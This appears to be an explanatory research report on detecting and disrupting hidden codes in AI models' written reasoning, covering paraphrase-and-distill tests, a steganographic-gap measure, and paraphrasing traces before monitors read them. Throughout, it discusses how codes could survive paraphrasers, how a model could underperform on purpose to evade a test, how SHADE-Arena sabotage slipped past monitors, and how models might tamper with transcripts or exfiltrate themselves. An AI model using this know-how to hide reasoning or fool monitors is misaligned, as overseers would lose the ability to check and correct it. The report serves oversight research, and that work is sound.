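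In the last step, each copy writes its own reasoning from start to finish, without a paraphraser. If the original traces contained a code that the model needed, only the first copy could learn it, so the second should score lower.

The empty traces show how much the written reasoning improves the scores. If a copy that answers immediately does nearly as well as the other two, the problems don't need written reasoning, so equal scores for the first two copies don't show whether the reasoning contains a code.

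### The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword 10,000 correct maths traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a copy saved partway through training), using a very common style so that the base model could easily learn the paraphrases. Roger dropped the roughly 10% of pairs in which the paraphrase was at least 25% longer or shorter than the original.

The copies then answered 1,500 problems from the standard MATH set. The copy trained on reworded traces scored about 1.4 percentage points below the copy trained on the originals. Each score had a standard error of about one point, so the gap could easily be chance. Answering without any trace lowered the score by more than 50 points. With a weaker base model, Roger also tried traces that only counted from 1 to 3,000, to test whether a trace helps just by giving the model more computation before it answers.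 Counting was no better than answering directly.

Variations on the test gave similar results. With four weaker base models, scores were much lower overall, but rewording the traces still made little difference. Deleting 5% of the words in the traces lowered scores slightly, and deleting 20% lowered them a lot. The deletions might have broken a fragile code, but ordinary reasoning might also fail with a fifth of its words missing. Scores fell by about the same amount for original and reworded traces, which is some evidence that the originals held no hidden content that the reworded traces lacked.

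Scores were slightly worse when the paraphraser reworded each trace in several separate chunks. Chunking may have broken up more of any hidden code, or the style, which now varied within each trace, may have been harder to learn. Roger hadn't removed the chunked paraphrases that were too long or too short, so the comparison isn't exact.

The copy learned some bad habits from the paraphraser, including writing "This is wrong" to express mild doubt. In one trace, it correctly worked out the sine and cosine of 330°, then wrote that the result was wrong and that the cosine should be negative, although it is positive. Errors like this could create a gap between the two copies even if the original traces contained no hidden code.

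Roger also roughly estimated the most that a code could contribute. The paraphrases looked different enough that rewording had probably broken at least a fifth of any link between the wording and the later reasoning. If so, the whole code would add at most five times the measured gap, or about 7 points, while the traces added 50 or more in total. By the same logic, a 5-point gap in a future model would make Roger very concerned, because most of its reasoning might then be encoded.

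This estimate is less certain than it looks. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gap could be as large as 4 points, and multiplying by five would give an estimate of 20. The copies answered the same questions, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes a model loses a fifth of a code's benefit when it loses a fifth of the code. A model that repeats each hidden bit many times could lose far more than a fifth of the code without losing any of the benefit. Roger acknowledges the related complication that a small part of the visible reasoning may provide most of the benefit.

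### The results for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the same test on a far more capable model. Anthropic took 9,000 maths traces from reinforcement learning and had Claude Sonnet 4 reword them, as in its earlier test of Claude Opus 4.6. The fine-tuned copies then answered each problem in an internal maths set 16 times.

Anthropic describes the scores for original and reworded traces as very similar. The text of the card gives no exact figures, but *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that part of the card, gives both scores as between 0.864 and 0.866 and the score for empty traces as 0.163. By those figures, the traces raised the score by about 0.70, and rewording them changed it by about 0.002.

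The traces came from an earlier checkpoint because repeating the work for the final model would have taken too many resources. Anthropic expects the final model would give similar results. Most of the reinforcement learning had already happened by that checkpoint, and Anthropic thinks a code would emerge gradually if it emerged at all.

Anthropic concludes that any information Sonnet 4 failed to preserve contributed little to performance, which follows fairly directly from the scores. It also concludes that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses on maths tasks. The second conclusion also assumes that Sonnet 4 would have removed a hidden code, and Anthropic doesn't describe planting one in the traces to check.

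Rewording can't reveal reasoning that a model leaves out of its trace altogether. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a model has to complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time, more often than any model Anthropic had tested before. When earlier models wrote long traces, they mentioned the harmful task in nearly every attempt, and the monitor caught them. Mythos Preview kept its written reasoning on the ordinary task. Anthropic warns that although the model probably doesn't encode its reasoning, it may not always write down what a monitor would need.

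Neither of two later cards lists a repeat of the paraphrase-and-distill test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than before, with more jargon. The card also includes results from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which told models to restrict their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. Mythos 5 complied 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the new model among the most capable the company had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

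Avoiding a word on request is very different from using a secret code. But a model that can't control its wording would struggle to maintain a code deliberately, and models seem to be getting better at controlling their wording. The result for Mythos Preview is therefore weak evidence about these later models, and the test is worth repeating on each of them.

### What equal scores can mean

Several situations can produce the same pair of scores. In the invented example below, a model scores 85% if it has everything it needs and 70% if it lacks either a useful code or some necessary steps.

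| What is really happening | Copy trained on originals | Copy trained on reworded traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is no code | 85% | 85% |
| There is a code, and rewording removes it | 85% | 70% |
| There is a code, and rewording leaves it intact | 85% | 85% |
| There is a code, but the base model fails to learn it | 70% | 70% |
| There is no code, but rewording loses necessary steps | 85% | 70% |

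Only the code in the second row produces a gap. Anwar and colleagues argue that the test is therefore hard to interpret whatever the result, and note that Roger had already acknowledged many of the problems.

Their main concern is a code that survives rewording. Mild rewording with instructions adapted from Roger's left most of their loan-summary codes usable. Paraphrasing may fail less often on maths traces, but overseers can't assume a paraphraser works without testing it.

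Roger cautions that a paraphraser may change too little, or may change the text in a way that a model can reverse. If it turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and vice versa, the second copy could learn the swapped code as easily as the first learned the original. Roger tried to prevent this by telling the paraphraser to standardise the format and having it sample its words at random. A paraphraser from the same family might also recognise a code and preserve it. Roger would be very surprised if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done so, but would like to see results with other paraphrasers. The choice is limited because the paraphraser must be willing and able to reword very long texts, and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly wasn't.

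The base model might also fail to learn a code from a few thousand examples, even if the trained model relied on it. If a copy fine-tuned on the original traces scores well below the trained model, that could be a sign of this problem, but fine-tuning on a few thousand traces may fall short of full reinforcement learning for many other reasons.

To check for both problems, a developer could train a model to depend on a known code in its maths traces, then run the whole test on it as a positive control. If no gap in scores appeared, equal scores for the real model would mean little. Neither Roger nor Anthropic describes running such a control.

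If the copies' scores differ, the developer should first check the paraphrases for missing steps and altered numbers. An unusual style might also make the paraphrases harder for the base model to learn. Repeating the test with a second paraphraser that has a different style would help, because a gap caused by the first paraphraser's errors should then change.

Even if the scores are equal, a code might also have helped the model discover good solutions during reinforcement learning. A copy trained on reworded versions of those solutions would benefit from them without needing the code. Roger still thinks it would be surprising for such a copy to score high if the model used a code, because the code would have to be useful for learning but unnecessary afterwards.

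The choice of task is a further limitation. Roger chose maths because traces improve performance there more than almost anywhere else, and because companies train so heavily on it. This makes maths a good place to look for a code that arises from the pursuit of right answers, but a model has no obvious reason to hide how it solves an equation, so a code meant for concealment is less likely to appear. The traces in the experiment were also fairly long, and Roger agrees that it would be worth testing shorter ones, where a model would have more reason to compress its reasoning.

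Roger worries more about codes in the meaning of a trace than codes in its wording, but guesses that current models use both equally little. The paraphrase-and-distill test can't confirm that guess, because rewording would preserve codes in the meaning.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need a paraphraser. If a trace contains content that only the model can decode, the trace should help the model more than it helps anyone else. They compare how much the trace helps the model with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability that can't decode such content.

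1. Choose a question with known answers that the hidden information would help to answer. It can be the problem the model was solving or something else, such as how to cheat on a test of the model's code.
2. Have both the model and the trusted reader answer without the trace.
3. Show both of them the trace and have them answer again. They must answer immediately each time, so that neither can work out the solution afresh.
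4. Subtract the reader's improvement from the model's.

If R₀ and R₁ are the model's accuracy without and with the trace, and S₀ and S₁ are the trusted reader's, the steganographic gap is

Δ = (R₁ − R₀) − (S₁ − S₀).

The normalised gap is Δ divided by the model's own gain, R₁ − R₀. When Δ and the gain are both positive, it is the share of the trace's usefulness available to the model but not to the reader. In the invented example below, the gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75.

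| | Without the trace | With the trace | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Trusted reader | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The measure depends on how useful the hidden information is, not how much there is. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles the answer, while pages of irrelevant hidden text produce none. The measure can also detect a code hidden in the meaning of a trace, provided the trusted reader doesn't interpret that meaning the same way.

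### Sun, Moon, East and West

To test the measure on codes they understood, the researchers trained three versions of a model to track a coin through a series of flips. The first reasoned in plain language. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third could write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The researchers then used the traces to compare the three versions.

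| Model that wrote the traces | Trusted reader | Model's gain | Reader's gain | Normalised gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four code words | Plain language | 52 points | About 4 points | 0.92 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Two code words | Plain language | 50 points | About 15 points | 0.70 |
| Plain language | Plain language | 35 points | 34 points | 0.01 |

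The plain-language reader got almost nothing from traces with four code words. But the number of unfamiliar words doesn't predict all the results. The readers in the second and third rows each faced two unfamiliar words, but the gap was much larger for the reader that knew none of the code. A reader that already understood "Sun" and "Moon" could presumably work out "East" and "West" from context.

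Letting a reader reason for longer also reduced the gap. The researchers made two untrained models reason for longer about the "Sun" and "Moon" traces before answering. The longer the models reasoned, the more often they explicitly worked out what the words meant. A monitor with more time to reason may therefore be able to read a code that it would otherwise miss, so an overseer should measure the gap with a reader that has as much time as the real monitor.

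The researchers planted each code in these experiments or trained a model to use it. The results confirm that the measure responds to known codes, but they don't show whether any model in public use has one.

### How the gap can mislead

The gap depends on which question the overseer asks. In another experiment, the researchers used a simple cipher to scramble the words in maths traces but left the numbers unchanged. The gap stayed near zero when the question was about the answer to the maths problem, because the numbers were enough to work it out, but it rose sharply as more words were scrambled when the question was whether the trace contained a remark about being tested. An overseer who had asked only about the maths would have concluded that the traces hid nothing. The researchers recommend asking many questions, each based on a specific threat, but this would still miss a threat that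 nobody has thought of.

Differences in ability between the model and the reader can also distort the result. Suppose the trusted reader in the invented example could already answer 85% of the questions without the trace and 90% with it. It would gain only 5 points, so the gap would be 35 points, even though the reader and the model ended up with the same accuracy. A weak reader may gain more from a readable trace than the model does, which causes the opposite error.

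In one version of the loan experiment, the model had learned to use a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. Given the summaries, the model and the trusted reader both predicted about 88% of loan decisions correctly. The summaries raised the model's accuracy by 11 points and the reader's, which had started lower, by about 22, so the normalised gap was −1. The researchers don't count tone as steganography, since any capable reader can use it. For an overseer, though, a gap of zero or below shows only that a monitor could use the information, and the monitor may not look for it.

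When the researchers instead asked for each applicant's nationality, neither reader could extract anything useful from the summaries, so the gap was zero even though the model had clearly learned to write them differently for the two groups. A model may be able to write a signal that it can't explain when asked.

The trusted reader can also do badly for reasons unrelated to encoded reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it inserted a hidden flaw into a program, then asked other models to recover the secret input that triggered the flaw. The gap was larger with readers based on GPT-5 than with readers based on GPT-4.1. Models from the same family may be better at reading each other's ciphers, or GPT-5 may have had stricter safeguards against such requests. If safeguards were the cause, the measure would have overstated how well the cipher hid the secret.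 Using several trusted readers helps, because a gap that persists with very capable readers is stronger evidence of encoded reasoning.

A model that recognises the test could hide its advantage by deliberately underperforming. In the invented example, the gap would vanish if the model answered only 60% of the questions correctly after seeing the trace. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder than underperforming on an ordinary test. Ignoring the trace would look suspicious, so the model would have to match the trusted reader's performance. The overseer can make that harder by keeping the reader's identity secret or using several readers. But they have not tested the measure against a model that tries to evade it.

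Delayed effects are harder to detect. A trace might contain a hidden instruction that has no effect until the model encounters a particular situation weeks later. The gap measures only the trace's effect on the test answers, so it would not reveal the instruction unless the overseer happened to ask about that situation.

### Choosing between the tests

A developer who wants to know whether reinforcement learning has produced a code should begin with the paraphrase-and-distill test. The test doesn't require guessing what the code conveys, and it covers everything that affects performance on the chosen tasks. It should include a positive control. But it requires the base model and thousands of traces, which usually only the developer has.

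The steganographic gap is better for testing a specific worry, such as whether a model's traces help it recover a password or cheat on a test. Measuring it requires labelled questions and permission to show the model saved traces, but no training, so an outside auditor could do it if the developer cooperated. It is also better if the suspected code is in the meaning of the text.

Neither test is suitable for checking a paraphraser that an overseer plans to install. The earlier test with planted signals is simpler for that. An overseer who worries that a model leaves its real reasons out of the trace has to watch what the model does.

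## Rewording a model's reasoning before a monitor reads it

An overseer who isn't sure whether a model's reasoning contains a code could reword every trace as a precaution. This can stop the model from using a code in its wording only if the model itself has to work from the reworded text. In the main study of the question, doing so lowered accuracy for most of the models. If only the monitor gets the reworded text, the model's accuracy isn't affected, but the model can still use any code in its original reasoning.

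### Who reads the reworded trace

The simplest design gives the monitor a reworded copy of the model's reasoning and leaves the original unchanged. The model in the last section, for example, records a coin's state by switching between numbered and bulleted lists. The monitor's copy might use bullets throughout, but the model can still read its original lists, so it gets the right answer.

In a second design, the paraphraser replaces the trace while the model is still working, and the model continues from the replacement. The model then sees only the paraphraser's choice of list, not its own. To keep track of the coin's result, it has to write "heads" or "tails", which the monitor can also read.

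A developer can also reword the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. Storing the coin's state in the list style then never helps the model reach a right answer, so training doesn't reinforce the habit.

When the text is reworded matters as much as who reads it. Suppose the model tracks 20 coin flips and the paraphraser rewords the trace once, at the end. The model can use its lists for all 20 flips and then write "The coin shows tails", which any faithful paraphraser will keep. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) warns against infrequent rewording because it destroys the hidden steps but preserves their result.

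| When the paraphraser rewords the trace | How long a code in the wording works |
| --- | --- |
| Only in the monitor's copy | For the whole task |
| Once, before the model answers | Until the model answers |
| After every step | Within a single step |
| After every step during training | It earns no reward beyond a single step unless it survives rewording |

These limits apply only to codes in wording, since a faithful paraphrase keeps a code in the content.

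### The cost in accuracy

Many models reason worse from a paraphrase of their own reasoning, even when there is no sign that it contains a hidden code. Von Recum and colleagues measured this on nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 competition maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved, and cut each model's trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reworded everything before the cut, and the original model then continued from the reworded text eight times.

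The researchers also tried other kinds of interference, such as adding a false mathematical statement to the trace. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer on the maths problems.

| Model | Reworded at 10% | Reworded at 50% | Reworded at 90% | False statement added at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.1% | 86.2% | 94.5% | 82.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.3% | 94.2% | 97.3% | 98.4% |
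| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.9% | 87.7% | 96.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 80.4% | 90.6% | 94.4% | 99.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 81.3% | 91.5% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.2% | 92.4% | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 91.3% | 90.3% | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

For five of the nine models, an early paraphrase did more damage than a false statement, by 12 to 19 percentage points. The models often responded to a false statement with "Wait, no" and corrected it. A paraphrase added no false statement for them to correct, and it also made them less likely to object to anything later. A classifier judged that 15.3% of the sentences in untouched traces expressed doubt about the reasoning so far, compared with 6.8% in the paraphrases and 7.6% in the text the models wrote afterwards. The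 paraphraser was instructed to preserve all information, but it seems to have treated "let me check" as a matter of style, and the models then continued in the more confident style.

Errors in the paraphrases are unlikely to explain the loss. A judge rated 93% of a sample of maths paraphrases as equivalent to the originals, and most of the models recovered easily from false statements anyway.

The researchers argue that when the models have less doubt, they stop too early and make more mistakes. Averaged over the five cutting points, rewording shortened the traces of seven models by 22% to 62%. But QwQ-32B's traces became 44% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, while Llama-Nemotron-8B's became more than three times as long and its accuracy still fell. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote much longer traces after every kind of interference, so we can learn little from its results about paraphrasing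 in particular.

On the logic problems, the researchers restored a little doubt by adding "Wait" after the paraphrase. This raised the share of problems on which most continuations were right by three percentage points when the paraphrase came early, but hardly changed it when the paraphrase came late.

EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B show that the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, and a developer might be able to reduce it by training a model to continue from paraphrases. So overseers should measure the loss on the specific model they oversee. A drop in accuracy isn't evidence of a code, because removing ordinary hesitation can also lower accuracy.

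### Whether the model notices

A model that realises someone has edited its reasoning might behave differently because it suspects a test. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect such edits. They altered half the traces of four open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and warned the models that someone might have done so. The models were usually no better than chance at detecting a paraphrase of the first half of a trace. Without the warning, they did no better than chance on any kind of alteration. When told that one step had been paraphrased and asked which one, the models identified it less than 10% of the time on a general-knowledge benchmark.

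But an overseer can't count on rewording going unnoticed. A model's internal activity may show that its reasoning was reworded even if its output doesn't mention it. Von Recum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this activity, and these distinguished reworded traces from original ones with up to 99.6% accuracy. Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading closed models, because outsiders can't edit those models' reasoning, and they point out that further training might improve detection.

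### Paraphrase invariance

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, call a model's reasoning paraphrase invariant if the model behaves and performs about the same when a paraphraser rewords every intermediate trace. Such reasoning probably doesn't depend on anything the paraphraser removes. Their proposed paraphraser would remove everything without a clear meaning to people, which can go beyond ordinary paraphrasing. For example, it could replace a 20-digit number that didn't follow from anything else in the trace with a random one.

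The paraphrase-and-distill test on Claude Mythos Preview measured something different, because nobody reworded the copies' reasoning as they worked. Sheffield and colleagues think the result suggests that current models can cope with some rewording after suitable training. They consider it unclear how paraphrase invariant these models are, and recommend that companies measure it.

They expect that running a model this way all the time would be much more expensive. A language model saves its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed, in what engineers call a key-value cache. When a paraphraser changes the text, the model has to redo those calculations. Suppose a trace has 100 steps of 100 tokens each, and the paraphraser rewords the whole trace after every step without changing its length. It writes

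100 + 200 + … + 10,000 = 505,000 tokens

for a trace of 10,000 tokens, and the model has to process all of them again. Rewording only the newest step would reduce the paraphraser's output to 10,000 tokens, but a code that survived its single rewording would then stay in the trace. The overseer would also have to discard the saved calculations for the original version of that step, because they could still carry the code.

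Given its drawbacks, Sheffield and colleagues suggest reserving constant rewording for cases such as important security applications or a model that monitors others. An overseer could also run a random sample of tasks both with and without the paraphraser and look for substantial differences, which could reveal sabotage that a model has to plan carefully and repeat often. If 5% of tasks involve such sabotage, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. If the model sabotages only one task in 10,000, the chance is 1%, so spot checks are poor protection against a rare but disastrous act, such as a model copying itself to an outside server.

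A weak paraphraser might miss important things, but a strong one, such as a copy of the model under suspicion, might be misaligned and collude with it. A capable model from another developer might be a reasonable compromise. The overseer should first run the planted-signal test on it, although a paraphraser that detected the test could remove the planted signals and still preserve real ones.

Even perfect invariance wouldn't prove that a trace means what it appears to mean. In principle, a model could use "good" to mean "bad" throughout, and a faithful paraphraser would keep the reversal. Sheffield and colleagues think a model is unlikely to develop a very sophisticated code of this kind by accident. They also imagine a developer deliberately training a small model to encode arbitrary data in sentences that can be reworded without losing the data. Reasoning encoded this way would be paraphrase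 invariant, but the sentences' apparent meaning would probably have nothing to do with what the model was working out.

### Training a model with a paraphraser

In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) makes the case for using a paraphraser during training. A safety case is an argument that a system is unlikely to cause a disaster. During reinforcement learning, a model's language may drift from ordinary English. If a paraphraser rewords the reasoning before the model continues, language the paraphraser can't understand will probably lose its meaning, and the model will get more answers wrong. Training should then favour language the paraphraser can follow. The paraphraser can't learn the model's new language because the developer doesn't train the two together.

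However, the model might also learn a code that survives the paraphraser. As an invented example, suppose a model gets 70% of answers right when it reasons in plain English. Reasoning in code raises this to 76% when the code reaches the model intact, but lowers it to 50% when the paraphraser garbles it. If the code survives half the time, the model averages 63%, and training favours plain English. If it survives 90% of the time, the model averages 73.4%, and training favours the code. Training starts to favour the code when it survives more than about 77% of the time. Training with a paraphraser can therefore discourage fragile codes and still reward robust ones.

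Training has produced codes that survive paraphrasing in at least one experiment. Schulz cites work by Mathew and colleagues, who trained two models until they could pass hidden information despite a paraphraser meant to stop them.

Schulz suggests using the paraphraser only in deployment, so that the model can't adapt to it during training. If performance doesn't fall, that is some evidence that the deployed model isn't relying on a code. If training without a paraphraser produces a code, the developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy with another that is as different as possible, hoping that a code adapted to the first fails with the second.

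Using a different paraphraser in deployment than in training makes sense for codes in wording. If the training paraphraser usually keeps sentences in order, the model may learn to store information in that order, and a deployment paraphraser that reorders sentences would destroy it. To choose a deployment paraphraser, the developer could plant several signals that survive the training paraphraser and see which candidate removes the most. But neither paraphraser would remove a code in the content. The model might also do worse in deployment simply because it isn't used to the new style, as many of the models in von Recum and colleagues' study weren't.

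### Separating the reasoner from the writer

An earlier proposal divides the work between two models. Daniel Kokotajlo and Abram Demski discussed it in the 2024 post *Why Don't We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?* The shoggoth, named after a monster from horror fiction, does the reasoning, and the face deals with users. Schulz calls them "Mind" and "Mask".

1. The Mind reads the question and writes a reasoning trace.
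2. A paraphraser produces several versions of the trace.
3. The Mask reads the question and one of those versions, then writes the answer.
4. The developer trains the Mind and the Mask on the quality of the answer, but leaves the paraphraser unchanged.

Separating the Mind from the Mask addresses a problem that a paraphraser alone doesn't. When one model writes both the reasoning and the answer, training it not to mention cheating in its answers can also stop it from mentioning cheating in its reasoning, even if it still cheats. This happens partly because the same weights produce both texts. With separate models, training the Mask's style doesn't directly change the Mind's.

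The paraphraser makes it harder for the Mind to send the Mask a code. But it rewords the trace only after the Mind has finished, so the Mind can still use a code in its wording while it reasons. Stopping that would require rewording during the reasoning as well. The two models also train together, so they might learn a shared code that survives paraphrasing. Schulz notes that freezing some of the models would prevent them from learning new codes, but would also limit how much their abilities improve.

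A more readable trace is useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI avoided safety training on the reasoning traces of its o1 model. Demski commented, with very low confidence, that he saw little benefit in companies doing this, because he thought large labs had a strong financial incentive to do little about worrying results.

### Training the paraphraser to help the reader

A paraphraser can also make a code readable instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained one on traces from the coin-tracking model that used four code words, such as "Sun" for heads. They rewarded it for reducing the steganographic gap between the model and a trusted reader, and penalised it if rewording changed the model's answer.

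The paraphraser could close the gap either by scrambling the code words, so that the trace no longer helps the model, or by explaining them, so that the trace also helps the reader. Because of the penalty, only explaining them earned the full reward. The trained paraphraser made the trace much more useful to the reader, kept its usefulness to the model and nearly eliminated the gap. A second paraphraser, rewarded for solving the task and preserving the answer but not for reducing the gap, didn't achieve this.

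This is the best evidence that a reworded copy can help a monitor even when the model never reads it. The result is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since rewording, like translation, can help a reader without adding information. However, the test was easy because it used four code words and every question had a correct answer. To set up the rewards for an unknown code, an overseer would need to guess what the code conveys. The overseer should also check that the paraphraser translates the reasoning steps. A paraphraser that worked out the answer itself and wrote it into the trace would also raise the reader's score, but it would misrepresent how the model reasoned.

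### What a monitor can lose

Rewording can remove the very details that would have made a monitor suspicious. The following examples are made up.

| Original trace | Reworded trace | Lost evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This looks like a test. Anyway, the total is 42. | The total comes to 42. | The model suspects a test |
| I'm not sure I'm allowed to do this, but I'll open the file. | Next, I will open the file. | The model doubts that it has permission |
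| Delete /backup, then clear the log. | Remove the old files and tidy up. | The exact folder, and the plan to clear the log |
| Soft-walk the checker, then submit. | Complete the check, then submit. | A strange phrase that might mean evading the check |

A paraphraser that kept every detail would avoid the first three losses, but it would also help hidden messages survive. Roger and Greenblatt got their best results by telling the paraphraser to keep only what was relevant to answering the question. A remark about being tested isn't relevant to solving an arithmetic problem, so a paraphraser following that instruction would remove the remark along with a hidden message. Sheffield and colleagues also worry that a paraphraser could remove true information that a model includes but doesn't need for its reasoning.

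Paraphrasing is especially likely to remove signs of hesitation. In a study by von Recum and colleagues, the paraphrases contained fewer than half as many expressions of doubt as ordinary traces, even though the instruction was to leave nothing out. A monitor that treats sudden hesitation as a warning would have much less evidence to use.

Neither study measured how much misbehaviour a monitor misses because of rewording. Anwar and colleagues tested whether a reader could work out the state of a coin, and von Recum and colleagues didn't use a monitor. To measure the effect directly, an overseer can collect traces with and without known misbehaviour and have the same monitor score the originals and the paraphrases. The overseer should set a threshold for each version so that the monitor flags the same share of harmless traces, perhaps 1%. They should also report results separately for each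 kind of misbehaviour, because rewording might clarify a confusing plan to steal data but hide a destructive command.

### Monitors that favour their own style

If the monitor is a language model, it may also respond to style. Napa and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models could recognise their own answers to some extent and tended to prefer them. A monitor based on the same model it checks might therefore be too lenient.

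It is less clear whether this applies to reasoning traces. The models in Napa and colleagues' study detected changes to other models' traces about as well as changes to their own, which suggests that they have no special familiarity with their own reasoning. However, the researchers did not test whether models preferred certain traces, so a monitor could still be biased.

Rewording might reduce such a bias by removing the familiar style, but it replaces that style with the paraphraser's. If the same model serves as monitor and paraphraser, every trace will be in the monitor's style, which could make it more lenient towards all of them. It would be safer to use an unrelated paraphraser and reword every text in a comparison.

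Suppose a judge prefers its own model's answers to a rival's 60% of the time, but only 50% after a third model has rewritten both. The rewriting may have removed a bias, or it may have damaged answers that were better. People would have to rate both sets of answers to find out. If they rated the two models' original answers equally good, the judge was probably biased.

### Keeping both versions

A monitor should normally have both the original and the reworded trace. The original preserves exact commands, odd phrases and hesitation, while the paraphrase may make an obscure plan easier to follow. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 bad traces from the originals and 75 from the paraphrases, with 65 caught in both versions. Flagging a trace when either version is flagged would then catch 90. If each version has a false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is at most 2%. The monitor has to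 read twice as much text, and the overseer also has to run the paraphraser.

When the monitor flags only the original or only the paraphrase, a person can compare the two. The paraphraser may have added an error, as when one inserted "This is wrong" into a correct maths trace, or it may have obscured something important. Nobody could tell which without the original.

If the model continues its reasoning from paraphrased steps, the overseer should save every original step with its paraphrase, because the final trace won't show what the model first wrote. The model shouldn't be able to edit these records. Sheffield and colleagues note that the AI models involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had a motive to tamper with their transcripts.

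### Reasoning that never becomes text

A paraphraser can only reword what a model writes, and a reasoning trace can be an inaccurate record of how the model reaches its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when nine models seemed to settle on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in their traces. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. A trace might still present several options as open after the model has settled on one, and a faithful paraphrase would repeat that misleading account.

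The amount of reasoning a model can do without text depends on its design. An ordinary language model performs a limited number of successive calculations before it writes a token. To reason for longer, it has to write something down and read it back, which gives the monitor something to read and the paraphraser something to reword. Sheffield and colleagues measure the longest chain of calculations that doesn't pass through readable text. For a standard model, this is roughly

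L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values the model uses to represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms round up to whole numbers. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 values per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60.

Some experimental models instead feed their internal activity back into themselves without turning it into words. If the model above did this for 1,000 steps, its depth would be about 5.2 million, and a paraphraser would have no text to reword from those steps. By comparison, Sheffield and colleagues estimate that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

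Sheffield and colleagues also report that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. The cause is unclear, but they think Astra's greater depth may have contributed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4. The researchers reply that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

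Schulz therefore proposes testing what a model can do without written reasoning before relying on a monitor. If the model can't carry out a dangerous task that way, it would have to write down some of its reasoning, and a monitor would have a chance to catch it. The test has to prevent the model from reasoning in its answer instead. It should also account for models that benefit from writing meaningless filler, which gives them more computation, and for models that deliberately do badly. If the model can complete the task without written reasoning, rewording its reasoning won't protect against that task, and the overseer has to rely on other safeguards, such as checking or restricting the model's actions.
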